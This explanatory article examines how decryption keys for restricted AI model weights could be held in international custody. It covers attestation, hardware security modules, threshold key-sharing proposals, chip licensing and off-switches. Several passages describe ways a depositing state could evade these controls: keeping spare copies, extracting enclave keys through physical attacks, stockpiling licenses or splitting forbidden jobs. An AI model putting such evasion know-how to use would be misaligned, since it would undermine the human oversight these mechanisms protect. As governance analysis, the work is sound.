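# International custody of decryption keys for restricted AI models

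## What it means to hold the key to an AI model

International key custody is a proposed way to enforce an international agreement that limits the use, copying or further training of powerful AI models. A state that owns one of these restricted models keeps it encrypted, and an inspectorate, a neutral agent or a group of other states has a say over when anyone may decrypt it. No such agreement is in force, and few authors have written about key custody directly. But much of the technology already exists, because AI developers and cloud companies have been building it for commercial use, to run valuable models on computers they do not fully trust.

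A trained model consists mainly of its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The weights and some comparatively short code are enough to run the model. The largest models have between hundreds of billions and a few trillion weights, according to *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper by the security firm Pattern Labs and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, gives a size of about one terabyte for the top openly downloadable models, which fits on a portable drive. He adds that a model may take 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs (the processors that do most AI computing) to train but only a few to run. A thief, or a government that has promised not to use its own model, therefore needs little equipment to run one.

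Encrypting a model reduces the problem of guarding a terabyte of data to that of guarding a 256-bit key, which is 32 bytes long. Using the model then requires both the encrypted file and the key, so a party that holds only the key does not have the model. Much of the idea's appeal lies in having different parties hold the two.

Encrypting weights at rest, on a disk or in a backup, is easier than protecting them in use, because a chip has to multiply the actual numbers to run the model. Cryptographers have ways of computing on data that stays encrypted throughout, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic judge them too immature for models of this size, so readable weights must exist somewhere whenever the model runs. Confidential computing, the industry's term for protection in use, keeps those weights inside a trusted execution environment, a walled-off region of processor and memory that the machine's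 own operating system cannot read. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) reports that this slows a small Llama model of 8 billion weights by under 7% and one of 70 billion by almost nothing.

### From the end of training to the first decryption

Suppose state A has just trained a restricted model in its own data center. Under the agreement, A is the depositing state, which means it encrypts the model and places the key in custody.

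A's engineers generate a random data key and encrypt the weights with it, so the encrypted file can sit in ordinary cloud storage. They then encrypt the data key under a second key, a step called wrapping, and store the wrapped data key beside the file, where it is useless on its own. Whoever controls the second key controls the weights, so the second key is the one that goes into custody. Changing who controls the model requires re-encrypting only the 32-byte data key, not a terabyte of weights. But if A's engineers generate the data key on an ordinary computer, they can keep a copy, which makes the deposit worthless. Pattern Labs and Anthropic report that, for models that need the strongest protection, the American research institute RAND calls for protected hardware to generate the key and keep it.

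The second key goes into a hardware security module, a hardened device that stores keys and uses them without releasing them in readable form. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes physical protection of this kind for a related device, a sealed enclosure around AI chips. Sensors track the electrical resistance of a mesh of conductors in the casing. If a drill or probe disturbs the reading, the device deletes its keys. A battery keeps the sensors running if someone cuts the power. The custodian is the person, body or state that holds the module for the parties.

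Now A wants to run the model, and the agreement allows it. A's machine has to pass attestation, in which its chips produce a signed statement identifying the machine's hardware and software. In NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow*, a verifier first sends the machine a random number that is used only once, so that nobody can replay an old answer. The processor and the GPU return measurements of their firmware, software and settings, bound to that number. The GPU's signature depends on a private key that NVIDIA fuses into the silicon at manufacture and never exposes to software. The verifier then compares the measurements with a list of approved values.

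If everything matches, the machine sends the module the wrapped data key and a newly generated public key. The module unwraps the data key, encrypts it under that public key and returns it, so that only the attested environment can decrypt it. The environment then decrypts the weights inside protected memory and runs the model. If anything doesn't match, the module releases no key. NVIDIA's *Required Capabilities* states that such systems must "fail closed".

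So the person who "holds the key" never sees it, but controls the list of approved values and the rules for release. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* (2025) leaves the decision whether to trust a machine to the key server, and describes the company's own work on such a system as early-stage. Pattern Labs and Anthropic conclude that anyone who may edit the release policy can, technically, decrypt the model. A custodian who keeps the module in a vault therefore has no real custody if A's administrators can change the policy file.

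The custodian must also keep the list of approved measurements current. Firmware updates change the measurements, so a delay in approving new values stops the model just as a refusal would. If the custodian is slow to remove old values, an attacker can bring back a retired program with a known flaw and obtain the key through it. The custodian has the most leverage before releasing the data key. After that, stopping the model depends on what the approved program does or on whoever can turn off the power. The arrangement can require the custodian to approve every use or to open the deposit only in defined emergencies, and the same machinery can support both.

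### The parties and what they want

In the commercial version of this system, the model's owner normally runs the key server because it distrusts the cloud company. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn against putting the server under anyone else's control with only software policies to guard it, because that party could decrypt the weights if it obtained the encrypted file. International custody would deliberately give another party control of the server, which is a strong reason to use a hardware module instead of a policy file and to keep the encrypted weights out of the custodian's reach.

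There is no treaty to consult, so the parties' interests have to be inferred. The best guide to the interests of the depositing state, A, is *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), which argues that states may refuse to limit their own AI if they cannot trust others to do the same, since one-sided restraint could leave them at a strategic disadvantage. A therefore wants its rivals' models under an equivalent lock. It also wants its own weights kept secret from those rivals and from the custodian. Finally, it wants to be certain of getting the model back whenever the agreement allows it, which gives it a reason to keep a spare copy.

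The custodian presumably wants a narrow mandate and a record showing that it kept to it. It has little to gain from decrypting anything, and a party's suspicion that it had done so would harm it greatly. The host state, where the custodian, its staff or its equipment is located, may value the standing that comes with the role. It has no right to the key, but its police can enter the custodian's premises.

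The other treaty parties want to know that A's model is not running in secret. Some will also want a share of its benefits. Baker and colleagues include benefit-sharing among the rules that an AI agreement might contain, and a state without a leading model of its own could reasonably ask for some use of A's. Granting that use would make secret use harder to rule out, because every additional machine that can decrypt the weights has to be monitored.

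### Preventing use, enabling use, proving non-use

People who speak of "controlling" a model through its key tend to conflate three powers: preventing the model's use, enabling someone other than the owner to use it, and proving to a skeptic that nobody has used it. A custodian can have the power to prevent use without having either of the others.

Suppose A has been honest about its model, having destroyed every readable copy of the weights and kept no copy of either key. The encrypted file is in A's data center, and the module is in a neutral country. The custodian declines every request for a year, so the model does not run during that time.

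During that year another party, B, asks to use the model for medical research. The custodian is willing, but it has only the key, and A, which has the file, declines to send it. To let B use the model, the custodian would need the encrypted weights, the code, suitable chips in a place B accepts, and a release policy that admits those chips. Lending a model is technically plausible. *Exploration of secure hardware solutions for safe AI deployment* (Future of Life Institute, 2023) describes a demonstration in which the institute and the startup Mithril Security packaged a model so that a borrower could run it on its own machines without seeing the weights, while the lender could meter its use and switch it off. That project uses "custodian" to mean the model's owner, not a third party with a key. The demonstration ran on ordinary processors rather than GPUs, and the institute did not consider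 it ready to deploy. A custodian equipped to do this for B would also be far more dangerous than one with only the key, because it would have everything needed to run the model itself.

B then asks for proof that A did not use the model during the year. The custodian produces its log, which shows no key releases. B answers that A's engineers might have kept a copy from before the deposit. They did not, but the custodian cannot prove it. Baker and colleagues distinguish between checking that declared uses of computing power comply with the rules and checking that there are no undeclared uses. A release log helps with declared uses. For undeclared uses, they turn to methods that don't require anyone to hold a key, such as accounting for the work of known data centers, searching for hidden ones, and relying on whistleblowers and national intelligence.

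The custodian is not the only party that can prevent the model from being used. Cohere's *Security Model*, security documentation from a company that sells encrypted model hosting, notes that whoever operates the machines can still stop or restart the protected environment. A can switch its own model off at any time, whatever the custodian decides, but under custody it cannot switch the model back on by itself.

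### What custody takes for granted

That addition is worth something only if three things hold, and the evidence for each is uneven.

No readable copy of the model may survive outside the scheme. Barnett explains that ordinary training makes this hard to ensure because it spreads many instances of the weights over different hardware and saves numerous snapshots. He calls verifiable deletion of weights "an unsolved problem". Training a model inside protected hardware from the start would avoid most of the difficulty, but it would not help with models that already exist. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) holds that such training is possible in principle.

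The chips must resist attempts by their owners to extract the keys. A has the machines in its own building and can call on state laboratories. In 2025, SecurityWeek reported that academic researchers had placed a device between processor and memory, extracted the keys behind Intel's and AMD's protections, and undermined the attestation of NVIDIA GPUs as well. Intel (2025) responded that its technology is not meant to stop physical attacks of this type. Petrie and Aarne think that nation-states can probably defeat even the best current tamper-proof enclosures. Sources also disagree about whether a GPU's main memory is encrypted. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) credits NVIDIA's Blackwell generation with encrypting it, though no cloud provider then offered those chips in the protected mode for testing. According to *CloakLM* (2026), the weights are stored there unencrypted behind access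 controls, because encrypting them would slow every calculation too much. The difference could matter a good deal to an inspectorate facing a government, though it hardly matters to a bank renting a server. On-site inspectors can make up for some of these weaknesses. Scher and Thiergart (2024) argue in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that physical access to data centers can often substitute for technical guarantees that do not yet exist.

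Finally, the model must be hard to replace. Barnett cites estimates that the computing power needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. After two years, A could train an equivalent model with a ninth of the original computation at the slowest rate, or less than a three-thousandth at the fastest. Distillation, which means training a new model on the old one's answers, may require less computation than training from scratch. *Frontier Model Extraction/Distillation* (2026), a working draft rather than an adopted internet standard, proposes controls on how much sensitive information a running model reveals, to complement usage quotas and the detection of unusual traffic. A locked model produces no answers to copy, but A may have stored many before making the deposit.

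## Proposals for shared or outside custody of model keys

One of the few explicit schemes for sharing the key to an AI model among states is described in just a few lines of a table and a footnote. Other authors have worked out parts of the idea, usually for other purposes, such as locating every running copy of a model or lending one to an ally. Their proposals differ most in what the key holder could do. Some would let the holder stop a model, some would show the holder where the model is running, and one would guarantee other states a copy.

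### Six of nine founding members

The scheme for sharing a key comes from Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a note by the philosopher William MacAskill. It proposes that a group of governments together build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially every economically useful task more cheaply than people can. The project would be modeled on Intelsat, an intergovernmental body for satellite communications. Its nine founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. China could join, but not as a founder. The founders would stop training frontier models outside the project, which would hire one or more companies to do the work. The United States would host half of the project's data centers and hold 52% of the votes.

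The project would, "if technically feasible", encrypt the model's weights and distribute parts to the founding members, so that nobody could decrypt the model unless two-thirds of the founders agreed (six, if there are nine). A footnote in the newsletter version, Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, suggests Shamir's secret sharing or a similar method. Shamir's method splits a secret into pieces so that a chosen number of them, here six, can rebuild it, but any fewer reveal nothing.

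The wording does not make clear whether each founder would get part of the model or part of its key. In Shamir's method each piece is as large as the secret, so splitting a one-terabyte model would require each of nine states to store a terabyte, and six of them would have to send their pieces whenever the group wanted to reconstruct the model. Splitting a 32-byte key is far easier and is the natural reading. Someone would still have to store the encrypted model, and Forethought does not say who. The obvious place is the project's data centers, half of which are in the United States.

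The location matters because the rule's stated purpose is to guard against defection by the United States, such as an American takeover of the data centers once AGI exists. If the United States seized a model stored on disk, it would have an encrypted file and one share of the key, and would need five other governments to help decrypt it. But a running model's weights are readable in memory, so seizing the machines would give the United States a working AGI without anyone's help.

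For that case, a separate measure would give the leaders of all the founding members access to kill switches on the data centers. Without encryption, a kill switch may stop the machines only until whoever has taken them over restarts them. Encryption alone would not stop copies that are already running. If both measures were in place and any one founder could use the switch, a single government could shut the model down, but restarting it would require six. Forethought doubts that the United States would accept the switches. In a milder variant, which the footnotes credit to Lukas Finnveden, each founder owns a fraction of the GPUs and can destroy only its own. If the other founders destroyed theirs, the American GPUs would keep running, along with any weights already loaded on them.

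The largest gap in the scheme is that it doesn't specify what the six governments would be approving. They might approve decryption once for each model, after which the project's engineers could use the model freely. Or they might approve each use, which would require a definition of "use", since governments can't vote on every question a user types. The draft treaty in the appendix lists deployment of a model among the project's major decisions. This suggests one approval per deployment, but Forethought never links that decision to decryption. Any version of the rule would be hard to apply during development, because a company training a model needs readable weights around the clock for weeks or months. The United States could seize those weights before the founders had voted on anything.

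The draft treaty has no clause on encryption either. For a major decision, the main proposal requires two-thirds of the votes and two-thirds of the founding members, but the draft treaty requires only two-thirds of the votes. States' shares of the votes are quite different from their shares of the key. Forethought presents the whole note as work in progress and expects most of the specifics to be wrong. MacAskill does not plan to continue this line of research and has since become more hesitant about having an international project at all. It seems fair to read the rule as a suggestion about who should have to agree, which leaves the engineering to others.

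### Vetoes and an escrow provider

In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) consider rivals that keep building AI separately. Their tool is a security processor that sits beside each AI chip in a sealed enclosure and enforces rules about what the chip may do. They list seven ways for states to promise that their AI will not upset the balance of power, two of which resemble custody of a key.

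One proposal is a mutual veto. In its simplest form, each bloc of states could disable much of the others' AI computing power through operating licenses, which chips would need to work. Aarne and Petrie consider a narrower veto, covering only training runs that advance the frontier or large new deployments of existing models, harder to implement. They don't expect states to use the veto regularly. Its value would be in giving states that have fallen behind leverage to get the leaders to slow down or share their technology.

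A veto over chips is less selective than a veto over weights. If bloc B withholds A's licenses, A loses its permitted models along with the restricted one, and A's banks and hospitals may lose theirs too. But chip licenses also let B do two things that a custodian with only the weight key cannot. B can stop a model that is already running, if the chips must renew their licenses regularly, and it can block a copy of the weights that A made in secret, if A runs the copy on licensed chips.

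Since any bloc can refuse, the veto in effect requires unanimity. Aarne and Petrie do not specify which states would form a bloc or who would run the licensing. An appendix discusses consensus, supermajorities and vetoes for updating the rules that chips enforce, but not for granting access to a particular model.

The other option would use custody to share access to models rather than restrict it. States would agree that whoever builds a leading model gives the others access to it, and the hardware could block deployment of a newly trained model until particular other states had received it. One difficulty is that state A's chips cannot verify what arrives in state B's data center. A might send a corrupted file, or B might receive a good one and deny it. Aarne and Petrie think such a rule would be hard to implement without a trusted third party that acts much like an escrow provider. Presumably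 the provider would take the model from A, check that it works, pass it to B and only then let A's chips start, though they don't spell this out.

They think it more likely that states would share models because of ordinary pressure from one another, perhaps at a market price. The recipient would run the model on guarded hardware, which would prevent it from copying the weights or removing the safeguards. The sender could not take the model back or see what the recipient did with it. Those terms would suit B, which wanted A's model for medical research and could not get the encrypted file from A. They would suit A much less, because A would permanently give up its lead.

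Both options depend on the enclosures staying sealed, and models are harder to protect than training rules. Aarne and Petrie point out that an attacker has to compromise many devices to train a forbidden model but may need only one to extract a finished model. Their inspection scheme would test a random sample of newly made devices, for example one in a thousand. At that rate, inspectors would have a 63% chance of testing at least one of 1,000 altered devices, but only a 0.1% chance of testing the altered device if there were just one. Sampling on this scale does little to protect the weights, though other safeguards would help, such as assigning devices to customers at random.

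Aarne and Petrie also suggest that where two blocs don't trust each other's engineers, each could design and make its own security processor. Every device would contain both processors and lock itself if their outputs differed. A custodian's key module could work the same way. Someone would still have to build a casing that both blocs trust, and Aarne and Petrie suggest putting one bloc's enclosure inside the other's. Countries outside both blocs could trust the result as long as the two did not collude.

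### Chips that hold the key, and a center that holds a layer

Scher and Thiergart discuss encrypting model weights as an aid to verification. Inspectors who want to know what a model is doing must first know where every copy is running. One way to establish this is to encrypt the weights so that only certain chips can decrypt them. Each chip keeps a private key and has a matching public key that anyone may use. If engineers encrypt the model for 5,000 chips in an inspected data center, a copy of the file is useless anywhere else, and inspectors can concentrate on those chips.

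This arrangement needs no custodian, because every chip on the list can decrypt the model whenever its operator likes, without outside consent. Whoever draws up the list controls access, and Scher and Thiergart do not say who that should be. A treaty could give the job to an inspectorate, which would then resemble a key server operator that keeps a list of approved machines. Scher and Thiergart warn that the scheme would probably not survive physical attacks on the chips without substantial hardening. One stolen private key is enough to decrypt the model and run it anywhere.

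Scher and Thiergart also describe a more unusual arrangement that needs no key, which they call "bottlenecked, distributed inference". A language model runs its calculations through a series of layers and needs all of them to produce an answer. A monitored international center would hold one layer and A would hold the rest. A's machines would compute the early layers, send the intermediate numbers to the center and get back what the later layers need. A could keep its own machines in secret facilities, because they couldn't produce an answer without the center. Scher and Thiergart call the idea speculative, rate its feasibility as medium and estimate that it would take one to five years to develop.

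For a treaty, the missing layer has an advantage over a key because the center could use it to stop the model in the middle of a sentence. The center has to run the layer for every token (a word or piece of a word) that the model produces. A custodian that has released a key, in contrast, depends on the approved software to enforce any further limits. But using the missing layer is slow. An ordinary model generates its answer one token at a time, so an answer of 1,000 tokens needs about 1,000 round trips to the center, which add 50 seconds at 50 milliseconds each.

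Both the host and other states would have to consider the center secure, because a thief who obtains the layer no longer needs the center. A must also be unable to replace the layer, for instance by training a substitute that behaves the same way. This looks hard to guarantee, because A sees the layer's inputs and outputs every time it uses the model, and those are the data it would need to train a substitute. If A trained the whole model itself, it also once had the original layer and would have to prove that it had deleted it.

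Monitoring would also be awkward because the center mostly receives intermediate numbers, which are much harder to interpret than a user's question or the model's answer. Scher and Thiergart propose that A send the text too, and that the center rerun a small fraction of the work to check that the text and numbers match. But rerunning even one answer from start to finish requires the entire model, so the center would apparently need all the weights, or access to a trusted site that had them, and would lose much of the safety that came from holding only a fragment.

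Scher and Thiergart have more confidence in physical security. They think the most promising way to monitor every running copy of a model is to keep its weights in a small number of monitored locations, protected against insiders, including the developer. They also list "cryptographic escrow", but they use the term for a state committing to an encrypted declaration at the start of negotiations and revealing its contents gradually during the talks, not for custody of model keys.

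### A working loan between an owner and a borrower

The model-lending demonstration by Mithril Security and the Future of Life Institute is narrower than these ideas, but it is working software. It runs the model in an enclave, a trusted execution environment that Intel's SGX technology creates inside a server processor. The enclave also protects the owner's usage measurements and off-switch, which the borrower cannot remove. The code is open source and builds on BlindAI, a tool that the security firm Quarkslab has audited.

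The Future of Life Institute suggests that the United States could lease advanced models to its allies in this way. The model would stay secret from the ally, and the ally's data would stay secret from the United States. The institute cautioned that ordinary processors have limited performance and that some hardware attacks still required countermeasures. The physical attacks on Intel's protections in 2025 have made the concern about hardware attacks more serious.

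The demonstration protects the weights from a borrower that never had them, whereas an arms control treaty has to keep them from the state that trained them, so the demonstration should not be treated as a prototype for such a treaty. Changing the roles would be fairly easy in software. An inspectorate could take over the off-switch and the measurements, and A could run its own model in the borrower's position. But A would have had the readable model before it was encrypted and could have kept a copy, which no enclave can prevent. The same software is much better suited to sharing a model, because a state that borrows one has no earlier copy to hide.

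### Off-switches in place of keys

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that states will sabotage any rival AI project that threatens to give one country dominance, a standoff they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. They name four things that could make it more stable: espionage, verification, sabotage by a single state, and "joint off-switches", with which several states could disable a project together. They mention the switches in parentheses at the end of a section, give no design, and do not explain who would operate them or whether one state could act alone.

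Hendrycks and colleagues give more attention to permissions for chips. They describe chips that must regularly obtain a cryptographic signature from the computing provider to keep working, chiefly so that smuggled chips would be useless. They consider it implausible that AI companies could protect model weights from the most capable states without crippling their own work. If they are right, a rival may have stolen a readable copy of A's model before A deposits the key, and the custodian would hold the key to a model that another government can already run.

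*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) with much more institutional detail. The treaty would ban training runs of more than 10^24 operations. A Coalition Technical Body would handle monitoring under an Executive Council that would at first consist only of the United States and China. Articles IV to VII, which cover training and chips, do not provide for custody of weight keys, but they include two powers that resemble parts of such custody.

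Article IV of the treaty would require states to report any training run above 10^22 operations and to give the technical body checkpoints (saved copies of the model) on request, including the finished model. The technical body could therefore come to hold usable weights, which is much more than a key holder has. These models would be fairly small, though, because the treaty would ban anything larger. DeepSeek-V3, an openly available Chinese model, took about three times as much computation as the treaty would allow.

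The chip monitoring methods allowed under Article VII include remote deactivation, which would let the Executive Council disable chips if it could not verify compliance. The Council takes active decisions only by consensus. If that rule applies to deactivation, China and the United States could each block the shutdown of their own chips. The technical body can also require a state to power off hardware that it cannot monitor adequately, but either country may veto the technical body's decisions.

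Under Forethought's rule, a model stays locked until enough states agree to open it, so a deadlock keeps it off. A deadlock over the Council's off-switch would leave the chips running, because both powers must agree to stop them. Requiring more states to agree makes models harder to unlock but also makes chips harder to stop, which negotiators would need to remember before copying a voting rule from one scheme to the other.

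Scher and colleagues do not need a lock on weights because they want to stop development before anyone trains a catastrophically dangerous model. They accept that people will keep running existing models, many of which anyone can download. They acknowledge that if a model could cause a catastrophe simply by running, limits on training would no longer be enough, and governments would need more invasive controls over its use. The draft offers the least guidance on that situation, where custody of weight keys would matter most.

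In the comparison below, the threshold is the agreement needed to run a model or, for an off-switch, to stop one.

| Proposal | Who holds the key, or what replaces it | What approval covers | Threshold | Level of detail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forethought | Nine founding members, each with a part | Decryption of the project's weights, whether once or for each use | Two-thirds of founders, or six of nine | Table entry and footnote, with no treaty clause |
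| Aarne and Petrie: mutual veto | Each bloc, through chip licenses | Use of AI chips or, more narrowly, frontier training and large deployments | Unanimity, since any bloc can refuse | Short outline |
| Aarne and Petrie: model sharing | A third party similar to an escrow provider | Deployment of a new model after other states have received it | Not stated | Short outline, with the third party's role undefined |
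| Scher and Thiergart: chosen chips | The chips themselves | Nothing further once a chip is on the list | None | Short entry that names the main weakness |
| Scher and Thiergart: missing layer | A monitored center with part of the weights | Every token the model produces | The center alone | Short entry with requirements and a time estimate |
| Future of Life Institute and Mithril Security | The model's owner | A borrower's continued use of the model | The owner alone | Working code, not ready to deploy |
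| Hendrycks and colleagues | Not stated | Joint disabling of an AI project | Not stated | A phrase in parentheses |
| Scher and colleagues | No weight key; the Executive Council can disable chips | Deactivation when the Council cannot verify compliance | Consensus, at first of two states | Draft treaty articles, with technical annexes still to write |

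## Recovery-only custody and per-use authorization

Forethought's proposal leaves open whether six governments would approve a model once or every time it runs. A custodian's role could range from storing a spare key that goes unused for years to approving each job before the model can start it. Two treaties could therefore both provide for "custody of the key" but give the custodian very different powers.

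### Four levels of authority

Recovery-only custody is the weakest arrangement. State A has a working key and runs its model as it likes, while the custodian holds a sealed duplicate that it may open only in events the agreement defines, such as the loss of A's key or a proven breach.

A stronger arrangement requires one approval to activate the model. A cannot decrypt the weights until the custodian releases the key to A's machines, but the release does not expire.

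The custodian gets more power if its approval expires. Petrie (2024) describes such a scheme for chips in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*. A license is a small signed file that lets one specified chip run for a set number of clock cycles. His example allows 10^15 cycles, roughly a week for a chip running at 1.5 to 2 billion cycles a second. The chip then halts until it gets another license. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) calls this kind of licensing "a controllable pause button", because an authority can stop the work by declining to renew.

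Under per-use authorization, the strictest arrangement, A needs approval for each job. The agreement has to define a job, which could be a single question, a user's session or a month of research.

| Level | Who can run the model on an ordinary day | What the custodian can stop | What it learns | What happens if it goes silent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sealed deposit | A, without asking | Other parties' access to the deposited copy, but nothing that A does | That A has made a deposit | A carries on without a backup |
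| One activation | A, once it has approval | The first start | Which hardware and software asked for the key, and when | A running model continues, but a new one cannot start |
| Renewal each period | A, until the approval runs out | Use after the current period | Where the model runs and perhaps how much, at regular intervals | The model stops when the period ends |
| Approval for each job | A, for approved jobs only | Any job that it has not yet approved | The stated purpose, time and size of each job, and perhaps its contents | Current jobs finish, but no new ones start |

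The boundaries in the table are less firm in practice. Protected memory loses its contents when the power goes off, so A's machines have to fetch the key again after every restart. If the custodian treats each restart as a new decision, a one-time activation becomes a renewal at irregular intervals. If the custodian's module answers automatically, the model can keep restarting without any action by the custodian's staff.

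An expired approval does not have to stop all use of a model. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes licenses as temporary passwords that let a chip do a set amount of work, after which it may shut down or continue at reduced capacity. A model whose approval has expired might similarly be limited in the number of requests it can answer.

### Why a spare key does not restrict the owner

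Suppose A encrypts its model, gives the custodian a duplicate key and keeps the original. The custodian cannot prevent A from using the model, because A has the encrypted file, the original key and its own machines, which are all it needs. A can still run the model if the custodian refuses every request to open the deposit or destroys the duplicate. If the custodian opens the deposit for other states, they may gain the model, but A keeps the ability to run it.

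The usual reply is that A might behave better if it knew that a breach would open the deposit to its rivals. That could be true, but the restraint would then come from the threat of a penalty, which works only if the other states also have the encrypted file. Carrying out the penalty would also give more states the model, which conflicts with the treaty's aim of limiting the use of a dangerous model.

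A could also weaken the threat without breaking any seal. It could train the deposited model further and use the improved version, for which the custodian has no key. An agreement could require a new deposit for every version, but the custodian would need a way to discover undeclared versions.

### What a sealed deposit is good for

Recovery-only custody has other uses, the simplest of which is continuity. If a fire or a cyberattack destroys A's keys, no one can use the encrypted model, including A. Chip licenses carry the same risk. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, warns that chips would stop working permanently if an attacker destroyed every key that could license them, and recommends keeping encrypted backups in several places.

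The internet already has a sealed deposit of this kind for the root key of the domain name system, which lets computers check that the addresses they look up are genuine. According to BTW Media's *DNSSEC key rollover and the governance of irreversible mistakes*, ordinary use of the key requires the credentials of three of seven officers, and recovery of certain master material requires five of seven recovery shareholders. A speaker at ICANN's *DNSSEC and Security Workshop* (2021) put the total at 14 officers, who meet roughly every quarter, and seven separate recovery shareholders, so the people who could rebuild the key have no part in its routine use.

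Another purpose of custody is later inspection. If other states accuse A of having built a model that can design weapons, inspectors could open the deposited version and test it. They would first need to know that it was the version A had used. Petrie and Aarne discuss hardware that would help by taking snapshots of a machine's memory at random times and securely storing a short fingerprint of each one. The developer later has to produce full snapshots that match the fingerprints. They also suggest keeping detailed logs on site and opening them only after an incident, like an aircraft's black box.

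Inspectors may not need to see the weights. In a double-blind evaluation, the tester does not see the model and the developer does not see the test questions. The nonprofit OpenMined makes PySyft, software for running such evaluations. Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute tried it in 2024 with GPT-2, an old public model, and part of a public biology dataset. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* reports that organizations have since used it with confidential material. In a treaty inspection, the custodian could release the key only to a protected environment that runs the agreed tests and returns the scores.

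The last purpose is to give other parties access after a breach. If A cheats and gains a dangerous lead, opening the deposit to them could reduce that lead. The key is useless without the encrypted file, so a copy of the file must already be stored where A cannot reach it. The parties would also have to accept that access cannot be revoked, because a state that received readable weights could keep them after A returned to compliance.

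### Why nobody can recall a released key

A key is a number, so anyone who can read it can copy it. The custodian can delete its own copy or declare A's copy invalid, but neither step affects a file on A's disk. Changing the key does not help either, because the new key protects only a newly encrypted file. A still has the old file and the old key, or the decrypted weights.

The custodian keeps some control only if A's machines can use the key without A's staff being able to read it, which requires a trusted execution environment. A program in that environment could erase the key when an approval ends. Without such hardware, A has its own working key from the first day of a one-time activation, so the arrangement becomes a sealed deposit.

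Even with the hardware, the custodian cannot rely on a remote order to erase the key, because A controls the cables and can block it. Petrie addresses the same problem for chips that may be shielded, offline and in unknown places. He proposes a dead man's switch, which stops the chip unless permission keeps arriving. A small circuit on the chip generates a random number and sends it to the authorizer, which signs a license valid only for that number. If the signature is valid, the circuit adds to a usage allowance. Each operation reduces the allowance, and at zero the circuit stops doing a simple task the chip needs to function. The allowance starts at zero whenever the chip powers on. Petrie would put thousands of these circuits in each chip, so that an attacker would have to disable most of them without damaging anything else. He estimates that 10,000 would take up less than 1% of an NVIDIA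 H100.

A countdown could control a model key in the same way, but it would protect the key less well than it protects a chip. Petrie's main design stores only public keys on the chip, so there is no secret to steal, and defeating one circuit gains an attacker very little. But a machine that runs a restricted model has to contain the secret, and the countdown can't protect that secret once an attacker has extracted it.

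*Attestable Audits* (2025), which proposes running safety tests inside enclaves, lists several known types of attack on enclaves. These include side channels, which reveal secrets through signs such as timing or power use. A custodian could stop approving a flawed version, but it could not take back a key that A had already extracted. The only fully separate safeguard is to withhold part of the model, as in Scher and Thiergart's split computation.

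### A public service, a research job and an emergency

Per-use authorization gives the custodian the most control in principle, but the custodian's actual control depends on how many jobs it must review and how quickly it must decide on each.

Suppose A offers its model to the public and receives 5,000 requests a second. If a human reviewer spends ten seconds on each, 50,000 reviewers would have to be working at all times. The cryptography is much easier because ordinary servers can sign thousands of approvals a second, and one exchange with the custodian might delay each answer by a twentieth of a second. The weights have to stay in memory, so the custodian would not release the key for each request. The approved program would instead hold each request until permission arrived.

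In practice, the custodian would approve the service as a whole, including the program, its safety filters, the permitted users and perhaps a daily limit. It could ask to see individual requests, but then a foreign or international body would be reading what A's citizens type. If it approved requests without reading them, it would be doing little more than counting them.

Per-use authorization works much better for a long research job. If A wants to run the model for 30 days to search for new battery materials, experts have time to read the plan and ask questions, and one decision covers a great deal of computing. The main difficulty is deciding where the job begins and ends. A could divide a forbidden project into ten harmless-looking jobs. Petrie and Aarne describe the same trick in training, where a developer reports the stages of one large run as several unrelated runs. A job that trains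 the model further also creates new weights. If those weights leave the protected environment without being encrypted under a key in custody, the approved job will have produced an unrestricted model.

The custodian may also want to check the job after it starts, since an approval on day 1 is little evidence of what the model is doing on day 20. Daily renewal would give the custodian 30 chances to stop the job, but a late renewal would interrupt legitimate work. Petrie suggests storing several licenses on a chip to avoid such interruptions. He also points out that owners could save up unused licenses to keep working after a regulator stops issuing them, so a regulator might demand proof that the owner has used the old ones before it grants more. A could likewise use stored licenses to continue the job after the custodian refuses to renew it.

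The military emergency is the hardest case. Suppose A reports that it is under cyberattack and needs the model to find weaknesses in its own networks. Aarne and Petrie use this task to show why hardware cannot recognize malicious use. Searching a system for weaknesses is equally useful for repairing it and for breaking into it, depending on what someone does with the results. The custodian would have a few minutes to decide and would get most of its information from A.

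The custodian might also be impossible to reach. For broken connections, Petrie proposes licenses that last days, with satellite links or hand-carried storage devices as a fallback. A week-long license would let A keep working through a week without contact, but it would also give A up to a week of use after the custodian decided to stop it.

The agreement must then say what happens when that time runs out. If the model stops, A's enemy can disable it by cutting the connection or attacking the custodian, but if the model unlocks automatically, A can escape the agreement by cutting the connection itself. An emergency override under A's sole control has much the same weakness as automatic unlocking, although the hardware could make a record that A cannot erase. A would then have to explain its use of the override afterward, but the record would not prevent that use. A state that takes the possibility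 of war seriously would probably insist on such an override.

### How frequent approval becomes an automatic rule

Nobody can consider even a few hundred decisions a day with much care, so frequent approval leads to automation. Petrie expects that chip owners could automate most of the reporting and license entry. In one version of his design, the regulator's key immediately signs any request from a chip that already has authorization. Approval is then the default, and human judgment matters only when somebody interrupts the process.

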